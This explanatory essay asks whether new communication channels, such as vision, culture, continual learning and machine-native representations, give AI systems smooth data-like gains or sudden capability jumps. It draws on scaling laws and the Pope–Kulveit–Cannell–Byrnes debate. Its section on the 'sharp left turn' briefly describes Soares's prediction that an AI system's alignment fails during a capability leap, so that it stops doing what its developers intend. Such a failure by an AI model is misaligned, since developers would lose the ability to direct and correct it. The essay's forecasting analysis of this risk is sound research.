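# New communication channels and AI capability: gains like those from more data, or sudden jumps

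## What a communication channel is, and how a data-like gain differs from a jump

A communication channel is any route by which information enters a learning system, leaves it, or passes from one system or generation to another. A new channel may improve a system much as more training data would, or it may enable the system to do something that no practical amount of extra data would have taught it. Researchers disagree about which to expect, and this affects how they forecast AI progress.

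Images are one example of a new communication channel. In August 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released an experimental version of its language model V4-Flash that accepts pictures as well as text. According to IlSoftware.it's *DeepSeek V4 sorprende con la visione e lancia la sfida a Claude Opus* (2026), the developers added a visual encoder (a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers) and an alignment module to connect it to the existing model, then trained the result further on understanding images. Each picture takes up about 384 tokens, the units in which the model also receives text, usually as words or pieces of words.

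Adding vision to a language model turns each picture into a few hundred more tokens in the same input, which suggests a gain like that from more data. But the old model could not process photographs at all, and training it on more text would not have changed that, which suggests a different kind of system. DeepSeek's text-only scores hardly changed (83.9 against 82.7 on Terminal Bench 2.1, for example), but they are weak evidence of whether vision helped the model's other abilities, because DeepSeek had set out to keep text performance level.

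*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a purer version of the experiment. The experimenters froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only a small network connecting them. The language model received pieces of the picture "exactly as if they were token embeddings", in the numerical form it uses for words. The experimenters also ran every test "blind", with the same model and question but no picture, so that they could subtract what the model would have got right anyway.

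### Four kinds of channel

Images and retrieval are both channels into a model. In retrieval, software looks up passages in a database and adds them to what the model reads.

Channels out of a model carry what it produces, such as text, pictures or commands to another program. The direction of a channel can matter a lot. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) trained models on text, images and sound together. Text data helped these models predict captions from pictures but made them worse at generating pictures from captions. Some channels lead out of a model and straight back in. In a chain of thought, for example, a model writes out intermediate steps that it can read back before it answers.

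When several models share a task, they communicate through channels. They can exchange written messages, or one model can pass its internal numerical states directly to another, which researchers call latent communication.

Channels between generations let each generation pass what it has learned to the next. Human language is the standard example, since it lets a child learn from people who died long ago. Similarly, AI developers train new models on text that older models produced. The present dispute grew out of the AI case, in a 2023 exchange between Quintin Pope, Jan Kulveit and Jacob Cannell over what language and culture did for humans.

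### Loss and the scaling law

To judge whether a new channel is "like more data", we first need to know what more data does. A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model text and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2, with natural logarithms, means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%.

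Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They found that one formula described the final losses fairly well:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are fitted constants.

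- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is to some degree unpredictable, even for a reader who knows everything about how people write.
- A/N^a is the penalty for limited size. Even a perfectly trained model with N parameters does worse than the ideal predictor.
- B/D^b is the penalty for limited training, since the model has seen only a sample of text and has taken only so many steps.

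The exponents a and b set how fast the two penalties shrink.

For text, Khandelwal and colleagues fitted b = 0.34. To halve the data term, D^b has to double, so the amount of data, D, has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7. Halving the term again takes another factor of 7.7, or about 59 in all.

This answer depends heavily on b. Hoffmann and colleagues reported b = 0.28, which gives a factor of about 12. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published figure and fitted the formula again. They got 0.37, which brings the factor below 7. The estimates differed mainly because the original fitting program had stopped too early. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue on theoretical grounds that b is one third, which would make the factor exactly 8.

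Halving the data term also achieves less than it might seem to. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions, has 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that description, the formula as Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it gives a loss of 1.974, of which 1.817 is the floor E, 0.082 comes from limited size and 0.075 from limited data. Halving that last piece would take more than 9 trillion tokens and would lower the total loss by about 2%. (What a 2% lower loss does for a model's abilities is another matter, and a contested one.)

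### Effective data

We calculate effective data by doing the same calculation in reverse. We measure the loss of a system with a new channel, then work out how much ordinary data the old system would have needed to reach the same loss. If the channel reduces the data term by a tenth, and b is 0.34, the old system would have needed 1.36 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues assessed retrieval this way, citing an earlier system in which retrieval had the same effect as roughly ten times as many training tokens.

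The conversion fails if the new system's loss falls below E + A/N^a, because the old system cannot get below that line however much data it gets. This can easily happen with captions. The ideal predictor behind E uses only the preceding words. A predictor that also uses the photograph has less uncertainty, so it can in principle beat any predictor that uses text alone, even one with unlimited training. On a caption test, then, images can bring a gain that more text could not. On an arithmetic test, the same images might be worth a few per cent more text, or nothing at all. Whether a gain is data-like therefore depends on the test, and the claim that a channel is "just more data" is incomplete unless it names one. A gain that the old system could match only with a thousand times all the text in existence is also a jump for most purposes, even though the formula still gives a finite number.

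The idea has a history. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, studied models that learned to predict code in the programming language Python. Some started from scratch. Others had first gone through pre-training, a long initial round of learning, on English text. The researchers then asked how much additional Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to match a pre-trained one. They called this quantity the effective data transferred, and where Python was scarce it followed a simple formula:

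D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python the model trained on after pre-training, and N is again the number of parameters. For pre-training on English text, the fit gave k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. In one case, a model with 40 million parameters trained on 300,000 characters of Python, and its pre-training on English helped as much as about 1,000 times that amount of extra Python would have.

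By the formula, a tenfold increase in the supply of Python cuts that multiplier by a factor of about 6.6, so the benefit of English fades as Python becomes plentiful. Among the smallest models with the most Python, the pre-trained ones ended up worse than those trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification and suggested that pre-training can leave a model in a state from which it has trouble recovering, though they did not test whether better tuning would fix the problem.

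Python was also the only target they tried. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took a model with 2.8 billion parameters at 15 stages of its pre-training and trained it further on five other datasets, among them company emails, recent mathematics papers and the genome of a cat. He fitted a different formula, with p for the amount of pre-training and f for the amount of further training data:

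L = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

As p grows without limit, the first term approaches zero, leaving G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap. G was 0.17 for the mathematics papers and 2.57 for a set of invented biographies, which suggests that how well general text substitutes for specific text varies greatly by subject. For images, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports smooth power laws in pre-training data, later training data and model size.

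Khandelwal and colleagues have since extended effective data to models that learn from several kinds of input at once. They count the distinct tokens of one kind, add progressively less for repeats, and multiply by a factor that is above 1 when the other inputs help and below 1 when they interfere. So a new channel can have negative effective data, as English did for the smallest Python models.

### Three patterns on a plot

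If we hold model size fixed and plot the data term against the amount of data on logarithmic axes, the old system gives a straight line that slopes downwards. What could the line look like once the system has a new channel?

The new curve could run parallel to the old one, shifted sideways. The new system then does as well at every scale as the old system would with, say, twice the data. One would expect this constant multiplier if the channel simply brings in more useful information, but changes that bring in no information can have the same effect. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, give the example of Muon, a training algorithm that earlier researchers found to be about 40% more compute-efficient than its predecessor across scales. Muon supplies no data and only changes how the program adjusts the parameters.

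The new line could instead be steeper because the exponent has risen, in which case the multiplier grows with scale. Suppose b rises by a tenth, from 0.34 to 0.374, and the two lines start from the same point. After a tenfold increase in data, the old system would need 1.26 times as much data as the new one to match it. After a thousandfold increase it would need twice as much, and after a millionfold increase, four times as much. These are all finite amounts of data, so strictly speaking the gain is data-like at every point. But the multiple keeps growing, and at some scale nobody could supply the data the old system would need.

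A change in training data can produce a steeper line, although a steeper line is often taken as a sign that the system has begun to learn in a different way. Chen and colleagues report steeper curves from changes of architecture, while Liu and Gore hold that such changes alter the coefficients but not the exponents. For data, *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that dividing the training effort differently among kinds of medical scan raised the average fitted exponent by a factor of 1.31. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports data exponents that fall steadily as the training material goes from simple artificial sequences to natural language. The choice of axis also matters. When Hernandez and colleagues enlarged their models while holding a small supply of Python fixed, the models trained from scratch stopped improving and the pre-trained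 ones kept improving. Plotted against model size, the two groups have different slopes, even though they differed only in the data they had seen.

Finally, the curve could show a step, staying nearly flat and then dropping within a short range. This is what most people mean by a jump. A step can arise in ordinary training, with no new channel and no change to the network, so it does not by itself show that the system has just acquired something it lacked. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) examines networks that show a long plateau followed by a sudden gain. The length of the plateau mostly followed smooth power laws in features of the task, such as the length of the input and how often material repeats within it. Most of these fits were very close, but no power law fit the results for one form of repetition. A pass mark can also make a smooth improvement look like a step.

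None of the three patterns settles the matter, even when the plot is clear, and it usually is not. At a single scale, a constant multiplier of 2 looks the same as a steeper exponent whose advantage has grown to 2, and only a wide range of scales can separate them. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, tested how well published training runs determine the curve. For four sets of runs, they searched for other curves that fit at least as well as the standard method's, and extended them to 300 times the largest training compute. The curves' estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread came from poor optimisation in the standard method, but better optimisation does not remove the problem. On an artificial dataset, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a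 Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise found that the predictions of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula got worse the further they extended beyond the runs used to fit it.

Another difficulty is that adding a channel usually changes other things too. A visual encoder provides pictures, but also extra parameters, extra computation and whatever the encoder learned in earlier training. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) describes a way to separate these effects. The experimenters shuffle the images or replace them with a uniform one, and in a separate run they swap in an encoder of the same design with random starting weights. If a benefit remains with the uniform image, the content of the pictures did not cause it. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) adds that a fair comparison has to state how data, compute and training time change along the axis of the plot. Otherwise, readers can mistake the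 effect of a different training budget for a different way of learning.

### Three positions, and why forecasters care

One view is that a new channel supplies more or better data. Its gains are data-like, and a sudden rise in ability means that a large supply has opened up. A rival view is that a channel can change how a system computes, much as new software changes what an old machine can do, and that this may cause a jump that no amount of data would have produced. A third view attributes the suddenness to thresholds and scoring. An underlying quantity grows smoothly, and we notice it only when it crosses a critical level or a pass mark. This view is compatible with either of the other two accounts of what the channel does.

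Whether channels produce smooth gains or jumps affects how well forecasters can predict their effects. If the gains are smooth, forecasters can measure them on small systems and extrapolate to larger ones, with all the uncertainty that Mlodozeniec and Frei found in such extrapolations. If the gains come in jumps, measurements taken before a jump follow the old trend, so forecasters can infer little from them about how large the jump will be or at what scale it will come, unless someone has already worked out what determines its timing.

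## The view that a new channel works by supplying more data

The best-known argument that language and culture acted as extra training data was a reply to Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), which predicted a "sharp left turn" in AI. Soares expects that at some point one team's system will start to work well far outside its training conditions and will master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, even though nobody trained it for its most skilled feats. He expects the system's alignment (its tendency to do what its developers intend) to fail at the same moment, but the dispute about channels concerns only the leap in ability.

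Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection worked on our ancestors continuously, yet the airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity that animals could reach rose abruptly with humans. People also reached the Moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares knew of the reply that humans pulled ahead simply because they invented culture, and that nothing arising inside an existing culture could do the same, but he chose not to argue with it. Pope (2023) developed that reply in full in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

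### Pope's argument

Pope starts with an ordinary animal species. Its members learn all their lives, through billions of small adjustments to their brains, but what they learn is lost when they die. The next generation inherits only a slightly different mix of genes, because some animals left more offspring than others.

Humans go through the same cycle, except that each generation passes on part of what it has learned before it dies. Pope compares this to distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. Older people, in effect, supply better training data for younger ones.

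This matters so much because brains learn far faster than species evolve. Pope holds that the abilities of individual brains rose smoothly as brains became larger or more efficient, but that this made little difference while each brain's learning was lost at death. Once culture let learning build up, human ability took off without any sudden improvement in the brain. He explains the breadth of human ability in the same way. Over many generations, people produced training data that covered more and more fields, a process we sometimes call science. If he is right, human history gives us no reason to expect a sudden gain in generality without a matching extension of the data.

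### How much depends on the numbers

To show the size of the effect, Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Evolution makes one update per generation. The brain makes

2 × 31.5 million seconds a year × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion updates,

which Pope gives as about 1.2 billion. He then supposes that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the lasting stock of culture. That leaves about 126,000 updates against evolution's one, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes.

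The result depends little on the assumed speed of the brain. With one update a second and 16 waking hours a day, the ratio is still about 42,000. Culture would also be faster than genes if a much smaller share survived. At one part in 10 million, it would be 126 times as fast, and the two would be equally fast only at about one part in 1.3 billion.

The weakest part of Pope's ratio is its assumption that one brain update is worth one generation of natural selection. He thinks this is generous to evolution, because brains probably use a stronger learning method. But a brain update is a tiny change in one animal, while a generation of selection tests genetic variants across a whole population. If a generation of selection stores as much useful information as 1,000 brain updates, culture's advantage falls from 126,000-fold to 126-fold, and at 126,000 updates it disappears. Nobody in the 2023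 exchange offered a measurement of how much information each stores.

Another difficulty is that the same calculation works for other species. If young chimpanzees picked up just a millionth of what their elders learned, then with Pope's other inputs, chimpanzee culture would outpace chimpanzee genes more than 1,000-fold. That would predict remarkable progress, which chimpanzees haven't made. So the one part in 10,000 has to be new information that adds to the existing stock and stays there, not just any information that the old pass to the young. Much of the later argument depended on this condition.

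### Cannell's version: everyone's experience, compressed

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and machine learning, reaches a similar view by counting data. He thinks the main new ability in humans was language, because it increased the supply of data. He grants that human brains also have an advantage in scale, since they are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and develop for longer, which he reckons gives them perhaps ten times the effective training compute.

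Cannell estimates that an animal with our lifespan and brain size would take in about 10^15 bits through its senses, and that this would be its whole training set. A human takes in the same amount, plus about 10^10 bits of language. People have carefully selected that language from about 10^12 bits of accumulated symbolic knowledge, which is a compression of the 10^26 bits that all the humans who ever lived took in through their senses.

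In Cannell's view, an animal's effective data is therefore constant, while a human's grows with the population. Even if effective data rose only with the square root of population, a thousandfold larger population would give each person about 32 times as much. Important inventions also tend to raise the population or make its knowledge easier to share, which speeds up further invention. Cannell's view allows for rapid progress, and he has extrapolated the faster-than-exponential trend to a singularity, where the curve goes to infinity, around 2047.

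Language makes up only one part in 100,000 of a person's sensory stream. It is valuable because earlier people have already selected and compressed their experience. Just collecting the raw material would take a learner something like 100 billion lifetimes, or fewer if much of that experience is repetitive. By the definition of effective data, this gain is data-like, because a finite amount of experience could in principle reproduce it for a brain able to use it. In practice it is also a jump, since no animal will ever live that long. Cannell accepts this and calls the change a metasystem transition, meaning a change in what a learner's data scales with. He thinks such transitions are rare, and denies only that making brains bigger automatically brings another.

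### Why Pope expects no repeat in AI

Pope concludes that the human takeoff was a one-time gain from using learning that had previously been wasted, and that AI training has no comparable waste. To recreate those conditions, a developer would have to train a model for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to the design and start again. Developers instead put most of their compute into one large model and use small models to choose the settings beforehand. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much compute as the final training run.

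Researchers have sometimes deliberately built a fast learner inside a slower one. In one well-known method that Pope cites, the inner learner used 10 to 40 times as much compute as the outer one, far less than a factor of a billion. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner learner's work.

When developers train a new model from scratch, they discard the compute used to train the old ones. That loss is small compared with the new model's compute, because each leading model uses several times as much as the one before it. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much compute as the newest.

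Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that a training run could produce a very different system for other reasons, such as a better algorithm. Pope had said that he did not expect any developer to suddenly gain 5 to 9 orders of magnitude more compute than all earlier ones, and Byrnes found that scenario much less plausible than the ones that worried him. Pope replied that his essay was mainly about whether evolution is evidence for a jump, and that jumps from other sources were more likely. His argument, if it succeeds, therefore removes only one of the reasons to expect a jump in AI.

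Pope himself names two routes to fast progress. AI systems could contribute to AI research, creating a feedback loop in which progress speeds up sharply around the time their contributions exceed those of humans. They could also seek out their own training data. To improve at bioengineering, for example, a system might gather and analyse new biological data much faster than human scientists do. Pope expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human case, because neither would suddenly introduce a learner many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also thinks researchers can study both routes on existing systems, and that extending a system's skill to a new field will be hard without data from that field.

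Byrnes rejects the last point in his later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He writes that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data. The game-playing program AlphaZero likewise became superhuman within days by playing against itself. Pope answers that this kind of learning works wherever a learner can judge its own outputs better than it can produce them, since it can then make many attempts and train on the best. Byrnes partly agrees, but argues that human judgement also improves in the process, without any outside source of correct answers. In his account, progress requires people to produce and transmit ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. He thinks Pope explained only the transmission.

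Most of what the mathematicians scribble in that month is wrong, and they learn from it because they can tell which parts are right. They could be described as producing their own training data, but that description has to include this filtering to explain why the scribbling is more useful to them than noise.

### Animals already had channels between generations

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, rejected the argument's first step, the claim that genes are the only way for animals to pass on information. Parents teach their young, and the young imitate them. Mothers also affect their offspring through hormones and conditions in the womb, and beavers leave dams behind. Kulveit argued that passing on some of what an animal has learned is so useful that ways of doing it have evolved repeatedly. He therefore finds it surprising that a huge, easy gain from passing on learning would have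 remained unused. He added that if transmission were enough, every species that learns a lot from its parents should have built a civilisation.

Pope replied that these channels are "at rough saturation". On a graph of useful information against generations, genes alone give a slowly rising line. A saturated channel raises the whole line by a fixed amount, because each generation of cubs learns about as much from its parents as the parents did from theirs. Human culture passes on more information with each generation, so it makes the line steeper as well as higher.

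A small model shows how close together the two cases can be. Let K be the stock of knowledge that a generation hands on. Each generation keeps a share r of what it inherits, works out one unit of new knowledge unaided, and makes further discoveries, h·K, that depend on what it inherited. The next stock is then

K(next) = (r + h)·K + 1.

If r + h is 0.99, the stock levels off at 100 units. If r + h is 1.01, the stock passes 2 million units after 1,000 generations. That difference of two percentage points separates a species with some useful traditions from one whose knowledge keeps growing. Cannell describes a threshold of this kind, where the new information passed on must outweigh what is lost at each death, and he thinks no animal channel without symbolic language comes close to it. So even if culture works purely by supplying information, a gradual improvement in the channel could change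 the results abruptly.

Kulveit objected that animal channels are not full, and that a young monkey watching its parents could take in far more than it does. Animals more likely pass on little because passing on more would not have benefited them. Some other change must then have made learning more valuable to our ancestors, and Kulveit suspects it was a change in kind, closer to new software than to more data.

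I would not call this a refutation, because knowledge can level off whether or not the channel is full.

 

Pope wrote that when one generation passes on no more than the last, the reason is that the channel is already saturated. Unless someone measures the channel's capacity separately, that restates the observation without explaining it.

Pope replied that he had not been trying to explain why humans in particular took off. He said that a large store of wasted learning was necessary for the takeoff, and that other conditions may have been necessary too. Kulveit objected that this version is harder to refute and less informative about AI, since almost anything might count as a wasted resource. Pope's conclusion about AI still follows in principle. If the takeoff needed a store of wasted learning and AI training has none, then AI won't take off in the same way, whatever triggered the human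 takeoff. But the argument then depends on AI having no such store, and on counting the right kind of waste.

Another commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* questioned whether better transmission would do much for most species. Meerkats with all their ancestors' knowledge might still live like ordinary meerkats and be perhaps 30% better at it. Every species would have a ceiling on this benefit, set by what its members can do with knowledge, and the ceiling may not have risen smoothly as human brains evolved. A sudden rise would count against Pope's claim that the brain needed no sudden improvement.

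### What AI systems learn in use and then lose

AI systems do lose what they learn during a conversation. A chatbot can pick up a new rule or a user's preferences, but its parameters are unchanged when the conversation ends. It resembles Pope's animals in this respect, since their learning dies with them. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the loss to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

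The usual reply, as one commenter on Pope's essay put it, is that developers use the vast majority of compute for training and comparatively little for running the models, so keeping everything that models learn in conversation would not release anything more powerful than training itself. Pope estimated that learning within a conversation and learning by training differ by no more than about a factor of ten, compared with about a billion for brains and evolution.

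That reply dates from a time when people used these models much less. *Continual Learning*, a page by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital about the company Trajectory, refers to trillions of tokens of agent interactions that go to waste. The figure is imprecise, and Sequoia has an interest in making the waste look large. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so even at face value the discarded interactions are comparable to one or several training sets of that size, far short of a billionfold increase.

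But a token of experience at work may be much more useful than a token of ordinary web text, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that its value could multiply. Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes him as saying that human-like continual learning might bring "a broadly deployed intelligence explosion" with no further progress in algorithms, because the AI would combine what all its copies learn on the job across the economy. A million copies working for one day would gather about 2,700 years of experience. Human experts can share their experience only by teaching or writing, and much of it gets lost. Copies of a model start with identical parameters, so a developer could in principle merge what each has learned into a single update for all of them.

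This is Cannell's population argument with copies in place of people. The size of the gain depends on how much the copies' experiences overlap, since the thousandth copy to do the same company's accounts will learn little that the others missed. If pooled experience behaved like text in the scaling law, with a data exponent between the published estimates of 0.28 and 0.37, ten times as many copies would cut the data term by a factor of 1.9 to 2.3. That gain would be smooth, but it might start abruptly, because the copies would already be deployed when a developer got pooling to work, and the model would go from learning from none of them to learning from all of them. Pope's essay compares the compute that developers spend on tuning with what they spend on training, which leaves out whatever deployed copies could learn.

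Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports a disagreement in 2025 over how soon AI models will be capable of continual learning. Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that it was a major bottleneck. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more optimistic. Mowshowitz argues that models could transform the economy even without continual learning, because people would build around what the models can do.

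The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, developers who try to update a model's parameters during use usually run into this problem or have too little useful data to make more than very small updates. The essay proposes instead giving the model a long context, good summaries of past work and detailed documentation, so that it can read what it cannot remember. Copies of the model could also pool their experience by writing notes for one another, though each copy would have to read the notes afresh and could use only as much as fits in its context.

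Others expect to solve the problem in the model's parameters. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind their training algorithm, continual backprop. He made this claim as a founder on an investor's podcast, and the lab has not yet reached its goal of a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning.

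As of August 2026, humanlike continual learning in AI was still a prediction. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel (2026) expects models that accumulate experience across sessions to disrupt how companies compete and how governments regulate AI, since current safety rules assume that developers finish training a model before deploying it. Forecasters don't know how much deployed copies learn that the next training set would not have contained anyway. Developers already train new models partly on the output of old ones, so some of the supposedly wasted experience already reaches new models.

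## The view that a new channel can change how a system computes

Pope and Cannell both measure culture by the amount of useful information it delivers. Jan Kulveit objected that this assumes an answer to what he considers the main question, "what is the type signature of culture". In programming, a type signature states what kind of input a piece of code accepts and what kind of output it returns. Culture could be data that a brain learns from, or it could be more like a program that changes what a brain does with the data it already gets. Doubling a learner's data usually makes it only somewhat better, whereas a new program, even a tiny one, may let a computer do a job it could not do before.

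### The telephone wire, the magic string and the hunters

Old telephone wires could carry far more information than voice calls sent through them. When people attached a modem at each end, the usable capacity of the same wires jumped. A late-1990s modem could receive up to 56,000 bits a second, fast enough to deliver the 10^10 bits of language that Cannell allots to a human life in about two days. Kulveit compares this to a software update and uses the example to distinguish a channel's capacity from how well the sender and receiver use it.

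Kulveit suspects that our ancestors' brains were like the wire. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the cortex are mirror neurons, which fire both when the animal acts and when it watches another do the same thing. He takes this as a sign that a wide channel for imitation existed long before humans, which is why he rejected Pope's claim that animal channels are saturated. The evidence is weak, because a neuron firing when an animal sees an action does not show how much the animal can learn from it. Pope could also accept the modem illustration and still call the result more data, since a modem only delivers more bits. The illustration does show how a data-like gain can arrive suddenly, when a new code makes use of capacity that already existed.

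Kulveit's next example involves almost no extra data. He imagines a fantasy world in which any human ancestor who repeats a certain string of 128 bits exactly can cast a spell that gives them a 50% advantage in fitness. People in this world might be able to pass on plenty of information for ages but gain little from it, because nobody has found the string. Once somebody finds it, and if children learn it from their parents, it spreads from one person in 10,000 to half the population in about 23 generations, or 460 years at Pope's 20 years a generation. The string is only about one part in 80 million of Cannell's figure for a lifetime of language, so someone tracking only the volume of information passed between generations would not notice when it appeared.

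Blind guessing would never find the right string of 128 bits, because there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. With real discoveries, such as how to keep a fire going, partial success usually brings some benefit. This makes them easier to find but the gain more gradual. Kulveit says we don't know whether culture began with a specific string, a piece of code, an evolutionary ratchet or something else.

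Symbolic language is the more realistic candidate. Cannell claimed that animal channels fall far short without it. Kulveit doubted this, but answered that if it were true, it would prove his own point, because a symbolic language is more like code than like a quantity of data. Symbolic language is digital, so a listener can recover the exact word from a mumbled one, and it compresses what people want to say. It also improves whatever channel people already use.

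Language also connects people of the same generation. Hunters who can tell each other which way the deer went, and who should wait by the river, are in effect running one computation on several brains. They benefit immediately, even if they never teach their children anything. Pope's account leaves out this gain because it deals with knowledge passed down the generations. Training each hunter separately on more data would not obviously replace the gain, because the most useful fact, where the deer is now, did not exist until the hunt began.

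Kulveit adds that people have taught sign language to apes, and he finds it plausible that a group of wild apes would keep using it and benefit. If he is right, a species can have brains capable of using a communication system it never invented. Researchers still dispute how much language the signing apes learned.

### Culture as a second evolutionary search

Natural selection is a search because genes copy themselves with occasional errors and the versions that copy well become common. Techniques, stories and customs also change as they pass from brain to brain, and some spread better than others. Kulveit claims that culture became a second vast evolutionary search once these cultural replicators crossed R > 1, meaning that each person who had a practice passed it on to more than one other person on average.

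Below that threshold, a new practice reaches an average of 1/(1 − R) people, including its inventor, before it dies out. That is 10 people if R is 0.9, and 100 if R is 0.99. A group that small is unlikely to include anyone who improves the practice. Above 1, the expected number of people has no limit, and improvements can build on one another. R could therefore rise slowly for a very long time with little effect, and then make an enormous difference as it passed 1.

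Kulveit describes the search as running on many brains in parallel, continuing after they die, and working faster than genetic evolution. He credits it with finding fire, versatile symbolic communication, and specialisation with trade. Cannell's threshold looks similar, but Cannell asks how much information survives each death, while Kulveit asks whether practices spread fast enough for selection to work on them. A tribe could pass a large amount of information between generations by handing down its rituals word for word, yet discover nothing because nobody is allowed to change them.

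This account is difficult to test on living people because, by Kulveit's estimate, genes have since evolved for about ten thousand generations in conditions that culture shaped. Human children absorb far more knowledge than young chimpanzees do, but that talent may be a result of culture rather than what started it. Kulveit draws a comparison with chihuahuas, which differ greatly from wolves, though nobody explains the difference by saying that their ancestors were unusually loyal.

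Kulveit argues that Pope's inference from human history to AI works only if we understand what caused the human takeoff, and he thinks we don't. He concludes that we cannot rule out jumps, but he doesn't predict them. Like Pope, he distrusts people who draw strong conclusions from human evolution, including conclusions about discontinuities. But he thinks that if something like culture can arise among AI systems, the human case points towards a jump, because the cultural search found several large advantages in a relatively short time.

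### The claim that the change was in the brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, and his colleague Soares make the stronger claim that a modest change in brain design made humans generally intelligent. They look for the decisive change inside a single brain, whereas Kulveit looks for it in communication between brains. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, AI developers could get a sudden jump in capability by improving the design of one system, without adding a new channel.

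Steven Byrnes defends a version of this view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as more or less one uniform learning algorithm that has about 100 million repeating units and starts from random settings. Its design has to fit in the genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design.

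Byrnes draws strong conclusions from this. He guesses that a system with human-level ability could train from scratch on something like one consumer gaming chip, using a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. He thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence may take only 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. Yudkowsky has put more weight on AI systems improving themselves, but Byrnes thinks the critical step will already have happened by the time a system is good enough at AI research to do that.

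The cortex shows that a very capable learning algorithm exists, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or some 750 megabytes, whereas a programmer can write the training code for a language model in a few hundred lines. The limit Byrnes cites therefore allows for a very complex algorithm. His history of inventions can also support the opposing view. If the first farmers and the first rocket engineers had the same brain design, the design does not explain the difference between them, and the most likely explanation is accumulated culture.

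Byrnes could reply that the brain's design produced the culture. He points out that children without a grammatical language create one, as with Nicaraguan Sign Language, and says that a language model trained without grammatical text would not. That would make language, the most important channel in human history, a product of how brains learn. Kulveit's ape example suggests instead that a capable brain can exist while the code is still missing.

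An obvious objection is that someone would have found such a powerful method by now. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies where large profits are possible, though he lists a few inventions that came late, including wheels on suitcases. A better objection is that a new method would first appear in weak, inefficient versions, so progress would look gradual from outside. Byrnes replies that takeoff would be gradual only if some bottleneck let the method do impressive things but kept it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he cannot think of one. His reply relies on not seeing an obstacle, and new technologies often run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.

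Critics also observe that several quite different architectures now perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind current language models. This suggests that data and compute set the limit on performance. But these architectures all learn in broadly the same way, so they could share a weakness that a very different learner would not have.

### Drexler's proposal for a language native to machines

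In the 2023 exchange, Kulveit mentioned an engineering proposal that would put his telephone example into practice. A language model that learns from another's outputs usually gets them as text, so it has to rebuild from words an internal representation that the other model already had.

In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) proposes that machines write and read in a medium suited to them instead of natural language, which he calls quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs). QNRs replace words with embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents meanings, and replace syntax with graphs, which record explicitly how the parts relate to one another. An embedding can stand for any word, and also for things that no phrase captures, such as the exact look of an image. A graph can represent any sentence structure, as well as other structures. Drexler concludes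 that the combination can be strictly more expressive than natural language.

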